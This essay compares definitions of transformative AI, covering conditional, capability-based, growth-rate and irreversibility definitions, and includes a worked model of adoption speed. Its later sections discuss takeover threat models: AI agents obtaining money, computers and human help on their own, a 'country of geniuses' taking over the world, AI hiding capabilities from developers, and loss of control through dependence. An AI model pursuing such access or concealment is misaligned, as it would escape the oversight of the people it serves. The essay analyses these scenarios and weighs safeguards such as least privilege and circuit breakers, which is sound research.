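A conditional definition appears to avoid these predictions. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, first released in 2023 by the research organisation Epoch AI, defines transformative AI as AI that, "if deployed widely, would precipitate a change comparable to the industrial revolution". AI can meet this definition while nobody uses it, just as a glass that nobody drops is still fragile because it would break if someone did.

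This allowed Epoch AI to forecast transformative AI without modelling firms, workers or regulators. In the model, transformative AI becomes achievable in the first year *t* when

*A*ₜ × *I*ₜ × *F*ₜ > *T*.

*I* is the money developers spend on the largest training run, in which a model learns from data, and *F* is the number of computing operations a dollar buys. *A* is a multiplier for better algorithms, which get more out of each operation. *T* is the number of operations needed to train a transformative system. Epoch estimates *T* partly from how much of a model's writing a human judge would have to read to distinguish it reliably from an expert's. Epoch reasons that AI able to write scientific papers indistinguishable from real ones could probably do science, and that cheap automated science would speed up growth.

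With its default settings, the model gave a 57% probability that this would happen by 2030. Epoch warned readers not to treat the output as its authors' overall view. It also described the model as a forecast of the date when transformative AI "will be deployed", although nothing in the inequality represents deployment. The model estimates when somebody could train the system. The words "if deployed widely" allow Epoch to call that system transformative regardless of whether or when anyone deploys it.

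The dispute is about what deployment requires, so whether it is fair to assume wide deployment depends on what the term includes. If "deployed" means only that anybody can buy access, the condition is easy to meet. But then calling a system transformative implies that access would lead to a transformation, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. They think that access has to come with new products, trained workers, reorganised firms and suitable laws.

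If "deployed widely" includes all of those, the claim becomes much easier to accept, perhaps too easy. A Roman steam engine might have transformed the ancient economy if its wide deployment had included coal mines, precision metalworking and a mass market for cloth. But those other changes would have contributed most of the transformation, so it would be strange to say that the Romans could have had a transformative technology and merely failed to deploy it.

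Whether it is fair to assume wide deployment also depends on what is preventing it. If an AI system could prescribe medicines as well as a good doctor, but the law required a human signature, the assumption would be fair because the legal requirement isn't evidence of how good the system is. If hospitals refused to use a system because it made dangerous mistakes with unusual patients, assuming that they used it anyway would mean either ignoring a fault in the system or imagining a better one. Critics of forecasts of rapid change often think the second case is more typical, because they expect developers to need a great deal of work in each field before general abilities become useful there.

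Trials can separate these cases to some extent. A pilot in twenty hospitals would probably reveal the dangerous mistakes, but we would learn less from it about what happens when everyone uses AI, because bottlenecks move. A law firm that drafts lawsuits ten times as fast may win business from its rivals, but if every firm does the same, the courts fill up and clients may wait as long as before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect long-term growth to depend on the sectors where AI helps least. This is a better argument against the conditional definition than their doubts that a test can imitate real workplaces, because a change comparable to the industrial revolution is a change in the whole economy.

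The condition that an AI be widely deployed is a fair way to separate how large its effect would be from when that effect would come, provided that whoever uses the condition says what deployment includes. It doesn't answer the second question, so an investor who learns that some AI would transform the economy if firms deployed it widely still doesn't know whether to expect that in five years or fifty.

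### Potential and deployment in "Levels of AGI"

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) went further and tried to leave effects out of the definition altogether. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, they rank systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. "Competent AGI", for instance, performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill. One of their six principles for a good definition is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment", which means that a system with the required abilities, once demonstrated, should count as AGI whether or not anyone deploys it.

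Morris and colleagues compare two definitions of AGI based on labour. One defines it as AI that has replaced a certain share of workers, which nobody can confirm without deploying the system in the real world. The other defines it as AI that is capable of replacing them, which a demonstration can confirm. They prefer the second kind of definition because laws, social attitudes and worries about safety can all delay deployment without making the system any less able. The second kind also lets researchers test for a dangerous ability in an isolated environment, without releasing the system.

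Morris and colleagues criticise OpenAI's definition of AGI because it refers to economically valuable work, which they think implies that people must deploy the system to realise the value. Narayanan and Kapoor read the definition in much the same way but remain interested in effects, whereas Morris and colleagues want a definition that people can apply in advance and are willing to consider the effects later.

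A system's potential still depends on how it is measured. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" because it drew better than most people, but they noted that it might only be "Competent" in practice, because most users couldn't write the instructions that produced its best work. They therefore add a principle that tests should resemble real tasks that people value and approximate how a system performs for its actual users. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats both principles, treating the potential to replace labour as enough if the tasks are realistic.

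How realistic the tests have to be is unsettled. Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark and left open which tasks it should include and what share of them a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, praises the framework for treating a system's autonomy separately from its abilities. But it notes that choosing the tests and certifying the results remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework, and that there is no formal procedure for revising it. A company that sells AI systems has some reason to prefer tests that leave out the difficult parts of a job.

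Later work from Google DeepMind is more explicit about what such tests leave out. Morris is also an author of this work, so the clarification comes from the same group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI with people on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, but says that these tests cannot replace trials of a system on the complete tasks it is meant to do once deployed. The cognitive tests help explain why a system fails, while the deployment trials help predict its economic effects.

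Morris and colleagues do, however, mention speed in a caption in the original paper, where they write that Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change once achieved". This is a tentative prediction, and the definition of the level doesn't depend on it. But Convergence Analysis quotes the remark and infers that Competent AGI plausibly marks the threshold for transformative AI. This turns a level defined by ability into a sign that society is about to change quickly. Morris and colleagues give a reason for caution when they write that greater abilities make new ways of using AI possible without determining which ones people choose. People might build AGI, for example, and decide not to let it work autonomously.

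### Results of the first two tests

The table gives the results of the entailment test and the advance-use test for each definition.

| Definition | Does it entail fast adoption? | Can people apply it in advance without a premise about adoption? |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, rough definition | No | No, they must predict that AI will eventually spread widely enough |
| Karnofsky, scientist clause | No | No, the new technology must spread |
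| Karnofsky, jobs clause | No | Yes, if trials are realistic |
| Karnofsky, surveillance clause | No | No, somebody must use the technology on a large scale |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Yes, compared with earlier revolutions | No |
| Epoch AI | No | Partly: they needn't predict wide deployment, but must know what it would do |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | No | Yes, if trials are realistic |

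One could quibble with the first "No", because the rough definition may exclude extremely slow diffusion. If AI took five hundred years to spread, other inventions would have changed the world in the meantime, and historians might not say that AI had precipitated anything. But the definition easily allows the several decades that Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

The right-hand column gives critics better support. The two definitions that people can most easily apply early, the jobs clause and Competent AGI, are also the ones that don't guarantee any effect on society. A forecaster who wants an early date and a large effect has to take the date from one definition and the effect from another. Karnofsky's text shows how easily this happens. His rough definition requires AI to cause a transition, but a few paragraphs later he says that AI need only have "sufficient ability to bring about major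 changes in the world". None of his definitions mentions speed, but a critic can still object that readers will take "able to" change the world to mean "about to" change it.

People who expect fast change can answer that AI might itself close the gap between what it can do and its effect on society. Convergence Analysis accepts that transformative AI would not transform society on the day it was developed. But it argues that "adoption" is the wrong way to think about AI agents that pursue their own goals, because the pace of change would depend on the agents' goals and abilities. An agent that could earn money, rent computers and hire people would not have to wait for cautious companies, such as insurers, to replace their clerks with AI.

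If an AI agent could put itself to use without waiting for people to adopt it, most of the history of electricity and steam would be irrelevant, because those technologies depended on people to put them to use. But this argument assumes that the agent could get access to what it needs, instead of assuming that people would adopt it. The agent would need bank accounts, computers and people willing to follow its instructions, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can refuse to give it these. Evidence that an agent could obtain them anyway would have to come from studies of how well people control AI systems, which neither a list of jobs nor a score on cognitive tests provides.

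## Definitions by growth rate, and the date given to transformative AI

Karnofsky did not specify the speed of the transition, but several later writers define the transformation by how fast the world economy grows. A growth rate is convenient because statisticians publish one every year. The size of AI's total effect is harder to measure because it depends on how rich the world would have become without AI. Even without AI, growth of 3% a year would make the economy ten times as large in 78 years.

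Forecasters who give transformative AI a date also have to decide which event they are dating. It could be the arrival of the system, the moment when its effects become practically certain, or the effects themselves. These events may be decades apart.

### Thresholds of 10%, 30% and ten times today's growth

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, suggested the lowest of the well-known thresholds. "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%," he said in *Satya Nadella*, a 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel. He also mentioned 7% and 5%, so he probably did not mean the figure to be exact. He proposed this benchmark as an alternative to definitions of AGI, and dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". METR nevertheless lists it among definitions of AGI, based on a news headline about "true AGI".

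Nadella doesn't assume that AI will spread quickly. He told Patel that deployment would be a real challenge, because firms have to change how they work. He thinks people who compare AI to the Industrial Revolution should be able to show "that Industrial Revolution type of growth", and he uses the threshold to test their claim. But he is wrong about the history. Growth during the Industrial Revolution was under 3% a year, so AI could repeat it and still fall far short of his threshold.

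Davidson (2021) sets a much higher threshold in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He defines "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of every country. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, so it doubles every 20 to 30 years. With explosive growth, it would double every two or three years, as he explains in his shorter *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021).

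Growth of 30% a year seems less implausible when compared with the last ten thousand years than with the last century. In the estimates Davidson uses, annual growth first exceeded 0.03% in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. He explains the acceleration by a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop ended in the late nineteenth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI systems could replace human workers and researchers, more output would pay for more AI systems, and the loop could start again. The economists in a survey he cites all thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average below 5% a year until 2100, though Davidson notes that the survey did not prompt them to think about advanced AI.

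"Explosive growth" describes an outcome, so Davidson can ask separately whether somebody will build the AI and whether the growth will follow. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he gave a probability of over 30% that human-level AI would arrive early enough for growth to reach 30% by 2100. He put the chance of explosive growth, given such AI, at more than a third, which makes the overall probability at least 10%. A reader who expects firms to adopt AI slowly can see which numbers to lower. Davidson also gave a probability of at least 25% that growth will instead slow until the world economy doubles only about every fifty years.

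In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software that causes a "tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming that people use it everywhere it would be profitable. In an interview with Filan (2021) for the podcast AXRP, she explained that the economy would double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five, which is growth of about 32% a year. One reason to choose a factor of ten may be that the growth rate has risen tenfold before, according to Davidson's historical figures, although the last such rise took about five centuries.

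Davidson leaves out Cotra's condition about profitable use when he describes her transformative AI as AI that "drives" world output to grow at roughly 20–30% a year. His wording requires the growth to happen, whereas hers would let a system qualify even if hardly anyone used it. Cotra also omitted the condition in conversation, when she told Filan that if you "dropped" a transformative model "into the world today", the economy would double within a couple of years and keep accelerating. That offhand remark, unlike her written definition, clearly assumes rapid adoption. Someone who expects slow diffusion might agree that AI would have this effect if everyone used it wherever it was profitable, but would deny that it would do so within a couple of years of release.

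Even the written condition is ambiguous, because "profitable" may or may not include the switching costs that Karnofsky's jobs clause leaves out. If those costs are included, it might be decades before most firms could use a system profitably, and we could infer little from the condition about what happens before then.

### What a rate threshold rules out

A growth-rate threshold implies that the transformation is fast once it starts, but not that it starts soon. Suppose a laboratory builds very capable AI in 2030, governments forbid firms to use it until 2070, and the world economy then grows by 40% a year. The AI would pass Davidson's threshold forty years after it was built. Narayanan and Kapoor's historical examples tend to combine a long lag with a gradual rise, so the two are easy to confuse.

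AI could also fall short of the threshold for reasons that have little to do with adoption. In Asterisk's debate on growth, Besiroglu gave a 65% chance of explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of the tasks that people do now. His opponent, Matt Clancy, gave 10% to 20% even if people deployed AI throughout the economy, with most of that probability near the low end of "explosive". They disagree this much even after setting aside how long deployment takes. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe a wider range among researchers, from the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years to forecasts of more than 30% growth every year.

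Some economists use "transformative" without any numerical threshold. In rich countries, output per person has long grown at a fairly stable rate, and workers have received a fairly stable share of income. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, call AI transformative if it breaks either pattern. A rise in growth from 2% to 6% would be enough, as would a collapse in the workers' share while growth stayed the same. This definition is therefore much easier to reconcile with gradual change than Davidson's threshold or Cotra's.

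### What Cotra's forecast dates

Cotra defined transformative AI in terms of growth, but she forecast when a project would first be able to afford the computation needed to train a single "transformative model". She used that year as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI, so her forecast would be useless as a guide to adoption in any year.

She began with the human brain, which shows that general intelligence is possible with a certain amount of computation. She told Filan that her central estimate was that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. She guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would have to be about ten times larger, because human designs are usually less efficient than evolved ones. She then estimated the computation needed to train a model of that size, and combined this with other approaches, such as counting all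 the computation that animals' brains performed during evolution. The resulting estimates spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

She converted computation into years by projecting improvements in algorithms, the falling price of computing and developers' willingness to spend. According to Epoch AI's summary of her report, the probability passed 50% in 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

The growth rate enters this calculation at only one point. Cotra imagined a "virtual human", a program that could do whatever a remote worker can do, about as well and as cheaply, and she judged that it would speed up growth tenfold. The summary's author suspects that she would have used the same comparisons with the brain with a somewhat different definition. If so, replacing "tenfold" with "fivefold" would have given much the same date.

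Cotra warned Filan that transformative AI might come later than her model implied, because developers might lack suitable data or training environments even when they could afford the computation. It might come earlier if several specialised systems together had the same effect. Neither adjustment accounts for how long employers would take to use the AI. Her 2050 date is for a capability, but it appears beside a definition based on growth, so a reader could easily conclude that she gave even odds that the world economy would be doubling every two and a half years by then.

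Davidson similarly writes that strong evidence for 3% growth until 2100 would rule out explosive growth, and would therefore rule out anybody developing transformative AI this century. This follows if "transformative" means that the growth happens before 2100, but not under Cotra's definition, since a laboratory could train such a system in 2080 and firms could take forty years to adopt it. Davidson is more careful in his separate probability estimates, where he includes time for growth to build up.

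### Dating by lock-in

Muehlhauser avoids this confusion in his 2019 note for Open Philanthropy. He mentions the chance that AI will bring about a change as large as the industrial revolution within several decades. In a footnote, he explains that he and his colleagues don't necessarily expect the effects to have occurred by then, but think there is a decent chance that developments in AI will have "locked in" those effects. He compares this to the industrial revolution, whose eventual impact may have been "essentially guaranteed by 1810", when most of it was still to come.

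In this sense, an effect is locked in by a given year if events up to that year make it practically certain to happen eventually. Someone could therefore believe that the effects of AI will be locked in by 2040 but that most people will not feel them until 2090. A forecaster who uses the lock-in date doesn't have to assume rapid adoption, so the objection that transformative AI presupposes rapid adoption doesn't apply to Muehlhauser's version.

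But another footnote in the same note gives the actual forecast, a probability of at least 10% that somebody will have "developed" transformative AI by 2036. The example of 1810 suggests that development might come long before lock-in, because James Watt's improved steam engine had been working in British industry since 1776. If the effects of steam were guaranteed by 1810, that was presumably because of more than thirty years of building engines, mills and canals, as well as the invention itself. AI's effects might likewise be locked in only after it had spread for some time.

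It also isn't obvious that industrialisation became inevitable in 1810. English textile workers began smashing machines in 1811, and a government that sided with them could have delayed the factories. It probably couldn't have stopped industrialisation everywhere, since other countries would have gone ahead. To say when something became inevitable, a historian has to judge how many alternative histories would have led to the same outcome. A forecaster has to make the same judgement without a record of what happened next.

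Narayanan and Kapoor would object here. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, they deny that a system's effects are settled by the time a company releases it. Their objection doesn't depend on speed. If Muehlhauser claims that developments in AI settle a system's effects in advance, he needs to argue that later decisions won't make much difference.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because people can be certain of an effect's size without knowing its character. By 1810 it may have been nearly certain that machines would transform production, but still uncertain whether children would work in the factories or which countries would grow rich. Narayanan, who now puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution, could accept that a transformation of roughly that size is already very likely. He would still deny that anyone has settled what it will be like, but that is compatible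 with a definition by size.

### Two worlds with the same AI

A simple model shows how much depends on the choice of threshold and date. In the model, two worlds gain the same AI capability in year 0 and differ only in how quickly people adopt the AI. In both, it eventually makes output ten times what it would otherwise have been.

Let *t* be the number of years since the capability arrived, and let *a*(*t*) be adoption, the share of possible uses in which people actually use the AI. Adoption starts at 1% and follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 100%:

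*a*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + 99 × *e*^(−*kt*))

Here *e* is the constant 2.718…, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. It equals 2 ln 9 / *T*, where *T* is the number of years adoption takes to climb from 10% to 90% and ln is the natural logarithm. Adoption reaches 50% in year ln 99 / *k*. The value of *k* is about 0.88 in the fast world, where *T* is 5 years, and about 0.11 in the slow world, where *T* is 40 years.

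Let *Y*(*t*) be output as a multiple of what it would have been without AI. The logarithm of output rises in proportion to adoption:

ln *Y*(*t*) = *a*(*t*) × ln 10

This means that each additional percentage point of adoption raises output by the same proportion, about 2.3%. At half adoption, output is √10, or roughly 3.2, times what it would have been. The growth rate due to AI, *g*(*t*), is the slope of ln *Y*(*t*):

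*g*(*t*) = *k* × *a*(*t*) × (1 − *a*(*t*)) × ln 10

The growth rate *g* peaks at half adoption, where it equals (*k* × ln 10) / 4. This rate is continuously compounded, so the ordinary annual rate is *e*^*g* − 1. The peak is 0.506 in the fast world, or about 66% a year, and 0.063 in the slow world, or about 6.5% a year.

| | Fast world | Slow world |
|---|---|---|
| Climb from 10% to 90% adoption | 5 years | 40 years |
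| Capability exists | Year 0 | Year 0 |
| Half adoption, output about 3.2 times as large | About year 5 | About year 42 |
| Output five times as large | About year 6 | About year 49 |
| Peak growth due to AI | About 66% a year | About 6.5% a year |
| Meets a size threshold of five times the output | Yes | Yes |
| Meets a threshold of 30% growth a year | Yes | No |

The same AI, with the same eventual effect, therefore counts as transformative in both worlds if judged by the size of its effect, but in only one if the test is 30% growth. Davidson's threshold applies to total growth, which includes growth that would have happened anyway. If that is 3% a year, total growth in the slow world peaks at about 9.7%, well below 30% and just below even Nadella's 10%. The AI would still easily count as transformative in Trammell and Korinek's sense, because growth of nearly 10% would break a pattern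 that has lasted more than a century.

If AI multiplies output by ten, its adoption must climb from 10% to 90% in less than about ten years for AI alone to produce 30% annual growth. In this model, the growth threshold therefore requires rapid adoption. It can also favour a smaller change over a larger one. AI that only doubled output, but made the same climb in two years, would pass the threshold because growth would peak at about 46% a year, while a tenfold increase that spread too slowly would fail. Requiring the growth to last for, say, ten years would prevent this.

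A forecaster who dates transformative AI by capability gives year 0 for both the fast and the slow world, while one who dates it by half adoption gives two dates about 37 years apart. Neither is mistaken. But a politician who hears "year 0" and expects the economy to look different in year 5 will be right in the fast world and badly wrong in the slow one. By year 20 in the slow world, adoption has reached only about 8%, and output is about 21% higher than it would have been without AI.

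The lock-in date depends on when people can no longer change the adoption curve, but the model leaves out their ability to change it. Its formula fixes the whole curve from the start, so both worlds are locked in at year 0. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that this assumes what they dispute. The slow world takes twenty years to reach 8% adoption, and in that time people could ban some uses, tax others or invent something better. The fast world takes two and a half years. Slow diffusion gives people many more chances to change where the curve ends up, which makes early lock-in less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

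The model also holds the AI's capability fixed after year 0. If AI kept improving, or if Davidson's feedback loop started, growth could pass 30% even with gradual adoption, because each use of AI would become more valuable over time. Evidence of slow adoption therefore isn't enough to rule out explosive growth.

It may even be wrong to give the two worlds the same capability date. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Cotra, Narayanan argued that AI must do much of its learning inside real organisations. Cotra asked whether AI might instead learn where data is easy to collect and transfer its skills to areas where it isn't. If it can, laboratories could develop the same system in year 0 of either world. If Narayanan is right, firms in the slow world would provide much less of the experience that AI needs, so the capability would arrive later there.

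## Definitions by irreversible change and loss of control

A threshold of 30% growth excludes even a very large change if it comes slowly enough. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone instead consider whether anyone could undo the change. In the 2021 revision of *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, they looked for what electricity, nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution have in common, and concluded that each brought "practically irreversible change" to the course of human life.

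They follow Aviel Verbruggen's account, in which a change is irreversible if its effects persist for a long time, undoing it would be impossible or prohibitively expensive, and it makes, ruins or damages something irreplaceable. They add "practically" because it is hard to be sure that a change could never be reversed in theory. A change is practically irreversible if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it.

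A change can become irreversible because people's lives depend on it. If a government tried to eliminate electricity now, hospitals and trade would break down and a great many people would probably die. Nuclear weapons permanently changed how great powers calculate the risks of war because nobody can unlearn how to use them. A milder example is the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, which has survived although people commonly think other layouts would be better.

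### Three levels of transformation

Irreversible changes differ in breadth (how many aspects of life they affect) and extremity (how large they are for their time). Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use these two dimensions to distinguish three levels.

| Level | Where the practically irreversible change occurs | Historical model |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
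| Transformative AI | In most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | As above, but extreme enough to change measures of human progress and well-being radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the paper's radical level, so the paper's own "transformative AI" can be a much smaller change. AI also reaches the radical level if it reverses a trend that people had thought practically irreversible, such as the inequality that colonialism left behind. Whether a change is irreversible therefore depends on the tools people have, and a change that nobody can undo today might be easy to undo in 2060.

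All three levels cover AI with the "potential" to bring about such a change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chose this word because nobody can be certain in advance how a type of AI will affect society. They mean a possible future, whereas Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind use "potential" for an ability already demonstrated. The word makes the definition easy to apply early, but perhaps too easy, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone set no minimum probability. They think wider use of existing surveillance technology could irreversibly change policing and the power of states. By their definition, some AI is therefore already narrowly transformative, even if governments never use it that way. In this example, the change would come entirely from diffusion.

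The middle level fits the slow-diffusion view well. It is modelled on general purpose technologies. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone adopt a definition in which these technologies start with much room for improvement and only "eventually" come into wide use. They add that large productivity gains often come only after many complementary innovations. Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same, and they give electricity as an example of a normal technology. AI that spread as slowly as electricity could therefore be both normal technology and transformative AI.

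Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave the timing open. They suspect that AI could spread much faster than electricity did because it builds on information technology that people already use, but their definition would still apply if this forecast proved wrong.

Slow diffusion may even make a change harder to reverse. Electricity became indispensable because people spent decades building factories, hospitals and homes around it. If Edison's first generating station had closed after a month, his customers would have gone back to gas lamps.

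### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI system or technology prepotent if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a manner "at least as impactful as humanity and unstoppable to humanity". A change can be irreversible without being unstoppable, since people may have been able to stop it before or while it happened.

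The words "would transform" make this a conditional definition, like Epoch AI's, so an unreleased system can be prepotent. But Epoch's condition is wide deployment, whereas Critch and Krueger's is simply deployment. They also count it as a "prepotent AI deployment event" when an AI becomes prepotent after its release, because humanity loses control from that point on, much as it would if the AI had been prepotent when released. The loss of control could therefore come decades after the release.

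Prepotent AI must have an effect at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Read literally, this is stricter than Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, which requires a change comparable to only one of those revolutions. Critch and Krueger treat the two thresholds as roughly equal, and so describe prepotent AI as transformative AI that is also unstoppable. They set no time limit for the effect, and humanity's own effect took thousands of years.

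"Unstoppable" here means that "no concurrently existing collective of humans" could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone suddenly agreed that they should. A transformation that continues only because people fail to cooperate does not qualify. Countries have found it very hard to give up coal, for example, but they could do it if they all agreed.

The transformation can count as unstoppable even if people can change its character. For example, people might be unable to prevent machines from taking over most production but still able to decide who benefits. Prepotent AI need not kill anyone. Critch and Krueger reserve the term "misaligned prepotent AI" for AI that would make the human species unable to survive.

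### Agents, single systems and speed

None of this requires an AI agent with plans of its own. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" to mean one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate. They avoid starting from superintelligence because the philosopher Nick Bostrom's arguments that it would be unstoppable seem to assume something like a rational agent. They point out that a virus can destroy a much larger organism without being more intelligent, because it only has to overcome the immune system.

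Critch and Krueger describe three capabilities that might make AI prepotent, and only one of them involves speed by definition. That one is replication so fast that AI uses up the Earth's resources before civilisation can intervene. Another is the ability to do independent research and engineering better than the world's top experts combined. The third is social skill, with which AI might persuade nations to give up control of their resources "suddenly or gradually". They also quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people cannot intervene in time, but their own definition includes irrevocability without requiring speed.

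Prepotence doesn't require a single system either. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, idealistic people set up companies run entirely by AI, hoping to make finance or manufacturing more efficient. These companies outcompete human institutions and expand into mining, oil and forestry, until together they can sustain and grow an economy without people. Humans then have nothing to offer in trade and lose their influence. Critch and Krueger think this machine economy could be prepotent as a whole, even though nobody was responsible for deploying it.

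The example doesn't establish prepotence, because people who lose influence through trade may still be able to stop the machine economy. If humanity were unanimous, it could still use laws and armies to dissolve the companies and cut off their electricity. The machine economy would be prepotent only if those measures also failed.

### Forty years of growing dependence

A more ordinary case shows how irreversible change differs from unstoppable change. Suppose that power companies around the world let AI run their electricity grids from 2030. It does the job well, so they stop training people to do it. If the existing operators' ages are spread evenly between 25 and 65, and they retire at 65, half will have retired by 2050 and the last will leave in 2070. Hospitals, farms and water companies do the same. Engineers gradually redesign the equipment without manual controls, which saves money.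 By 2070, shutting down the AI would leave cities without clean water within days.

The society in this story has changed in a practically irreversible way, because abandoning AI would be extremely disruptive and there is no working substitute. The change took forty years and did not require any AI to have goals of its own.

It is less clear that the AI is prepotent, even if it has changed the Earth enough. People could not stop depending on the AI overnight, but if everyone agreed, they might manage it over twenty years. They could leave the AI running while engineers studied the old manuals, trained successors and restored the manual controls. If that would work, people in 2070 depend on AI much as people now depend on electricity, which they can hardly do without but still control. The AI is prepotent only if something also prevents this slow withdrawal. For example, the redesigned grid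 might be too complicated for anyone to understand without the AI's help, and that help might be misleading.

Critch and Krueger accept that people can lose control by becoming weaker. They worry that humans will decline physically and mentally if machines do most of their work. They also describe a war that weakens humanity so much that it can no longer survive a technology already deployed. Likewise, people might be able to stop the grid AI in 2040 but not in 2070, even if its code hasn't changed.

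The slow version gives people more time to act. On Critch and Krueger's timeline, AI may become transformative well before it becomes prepotent. In the story, the gap might last twenty or thirty years, and power companies could keep training a few human operators throughout at modest cost.

### Capability, power and "powerful AI"

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to what prepotence suggests about human agency, regardless of how quickly AI is assumed to spread. Their essay on AGI in AI as Normal Technology treats capability as a property of the system itself, but says that the system's power to change its environment depends on how people design the setting it works in. For example, a program that can write flawless payment orders has that capability even on a laptop with no internet connection, but it can move money only if a bank connects it to the bank's payment system.

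In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared loss of control into two steps. More capable AI systems first gain more power, and people then lose control of them. Those who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, which aims to keep even very powerful AI from acting against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing indefinitely but think that people can keep more capable systems from gaining more power. Their recommendations include monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety limit, and the cybersecurity principle of least privilege, which means giving each system only the access its task requires.

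Narayanan and Kapoor apply the distinction between capability and power to the term "powerful AI", which comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. His *Machines of Loving Grace* uses it for a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. The model has every interface available to a person working remotely, including internet access, so it can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor classify proving unsolved theorems as a capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments as power, because people have to let the system do them. Amodei also imagines millions of copies running at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which supports their point because somebody has to supply the computers.

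Amodei could reply that he is describing skill at ordering materials, whether or not anyone permits it. But in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeats the definition and draws conclusions about power. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 50 million inhabitants and argues that it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, or of doing other things that everyone else "doesn't want and can't stop". That is very close to Critch and Krueger's condition.

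The comparison with a country assumes much of what Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. Amodei mentions Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, which had territory, factories and armies. The geniuses in a data centre start with whatever connections its owners provide, and the owners can turn off the electricity. Amodei considers the objection that the geniuses have no bodies, and answers that they could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or speed up robotics research and build their own robots. He adds that people already do plenty of work for others they have never met.

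The disagreement is therefore about whether AI can take access that nobody meant to give it. Some capabilities, such as breaking into computers or deceiving people, are themselves ways of gaining access, so power can follow from capability more directly than the laptop example suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that defenders can use AI too. They also predicted in 2025 that AI would not become meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They were unimpressed by tests in which the most a person could lose was a £20 bonus that went to charity. If their prediction is wrong, the distinction between capability and power will still make sense, but people will have less control over how much power AI has.

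Whether a system can be stopped thus depends on the system itself, the access it has or can get, and the strength of the people who try to stop it. Critch and Krueger partly recognise this by defining prepotence "relative to humanity". They also say that recognising prepotent AI would require a rigorous scientific theory, partly because a system might behave in ways that hide its capabilities from developers. So nobody can establish prepotence from test scores alone. Anyone who calls a system prepotent before its release is also predicting what access it will have and how people will respond.

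The only speed in Amodei's definition is the speed at which the AI works. He rejects the idea that powerful AI would transform the world in seconds or days, and mentions some of the same obstacles as Narayanan and Kapoor, such as the length of experiments, the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. But he thinks AI will increasingly find ways around these obstacles, so he expects radical effects within five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformation to take decades.

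### Granting access step by step

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations won't give AI dangerous amounts of power because it has to earn their trust. A system must perform reliably in less critical work long before anyone lets it make important decisions. If a company told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, the company would shut it down and redesign it.

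This is a convincing safeguard against AI that makes obvious mistakes, but it also explains how AI could accumulate power without anyone deciding to hand over control. In the story about the grid, each company that gives AI another task has years of evidence that AI will do it well. By the time people wonder whether they could manage without AI, they will have come to depend on it through decisions that were nearly all reasonable when they made them.

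Narayanan and Kapoor admit that letting AI complete larger tasks from start to finish will be an "ever-present temptation". They expect the resulting risks to act as a natural check, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their example is self-driving cars, where Cruise deployed more aggressively than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. But crashes are easy to notice and to blame on a company. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media has gone differently, because it is hard to prove what harm a recommendation algorithm has done, and regulators have been slow to act. Dependence on AI may be more like social media, since a power company whose grid works perfectly has no warning that it should have kept its human operators.

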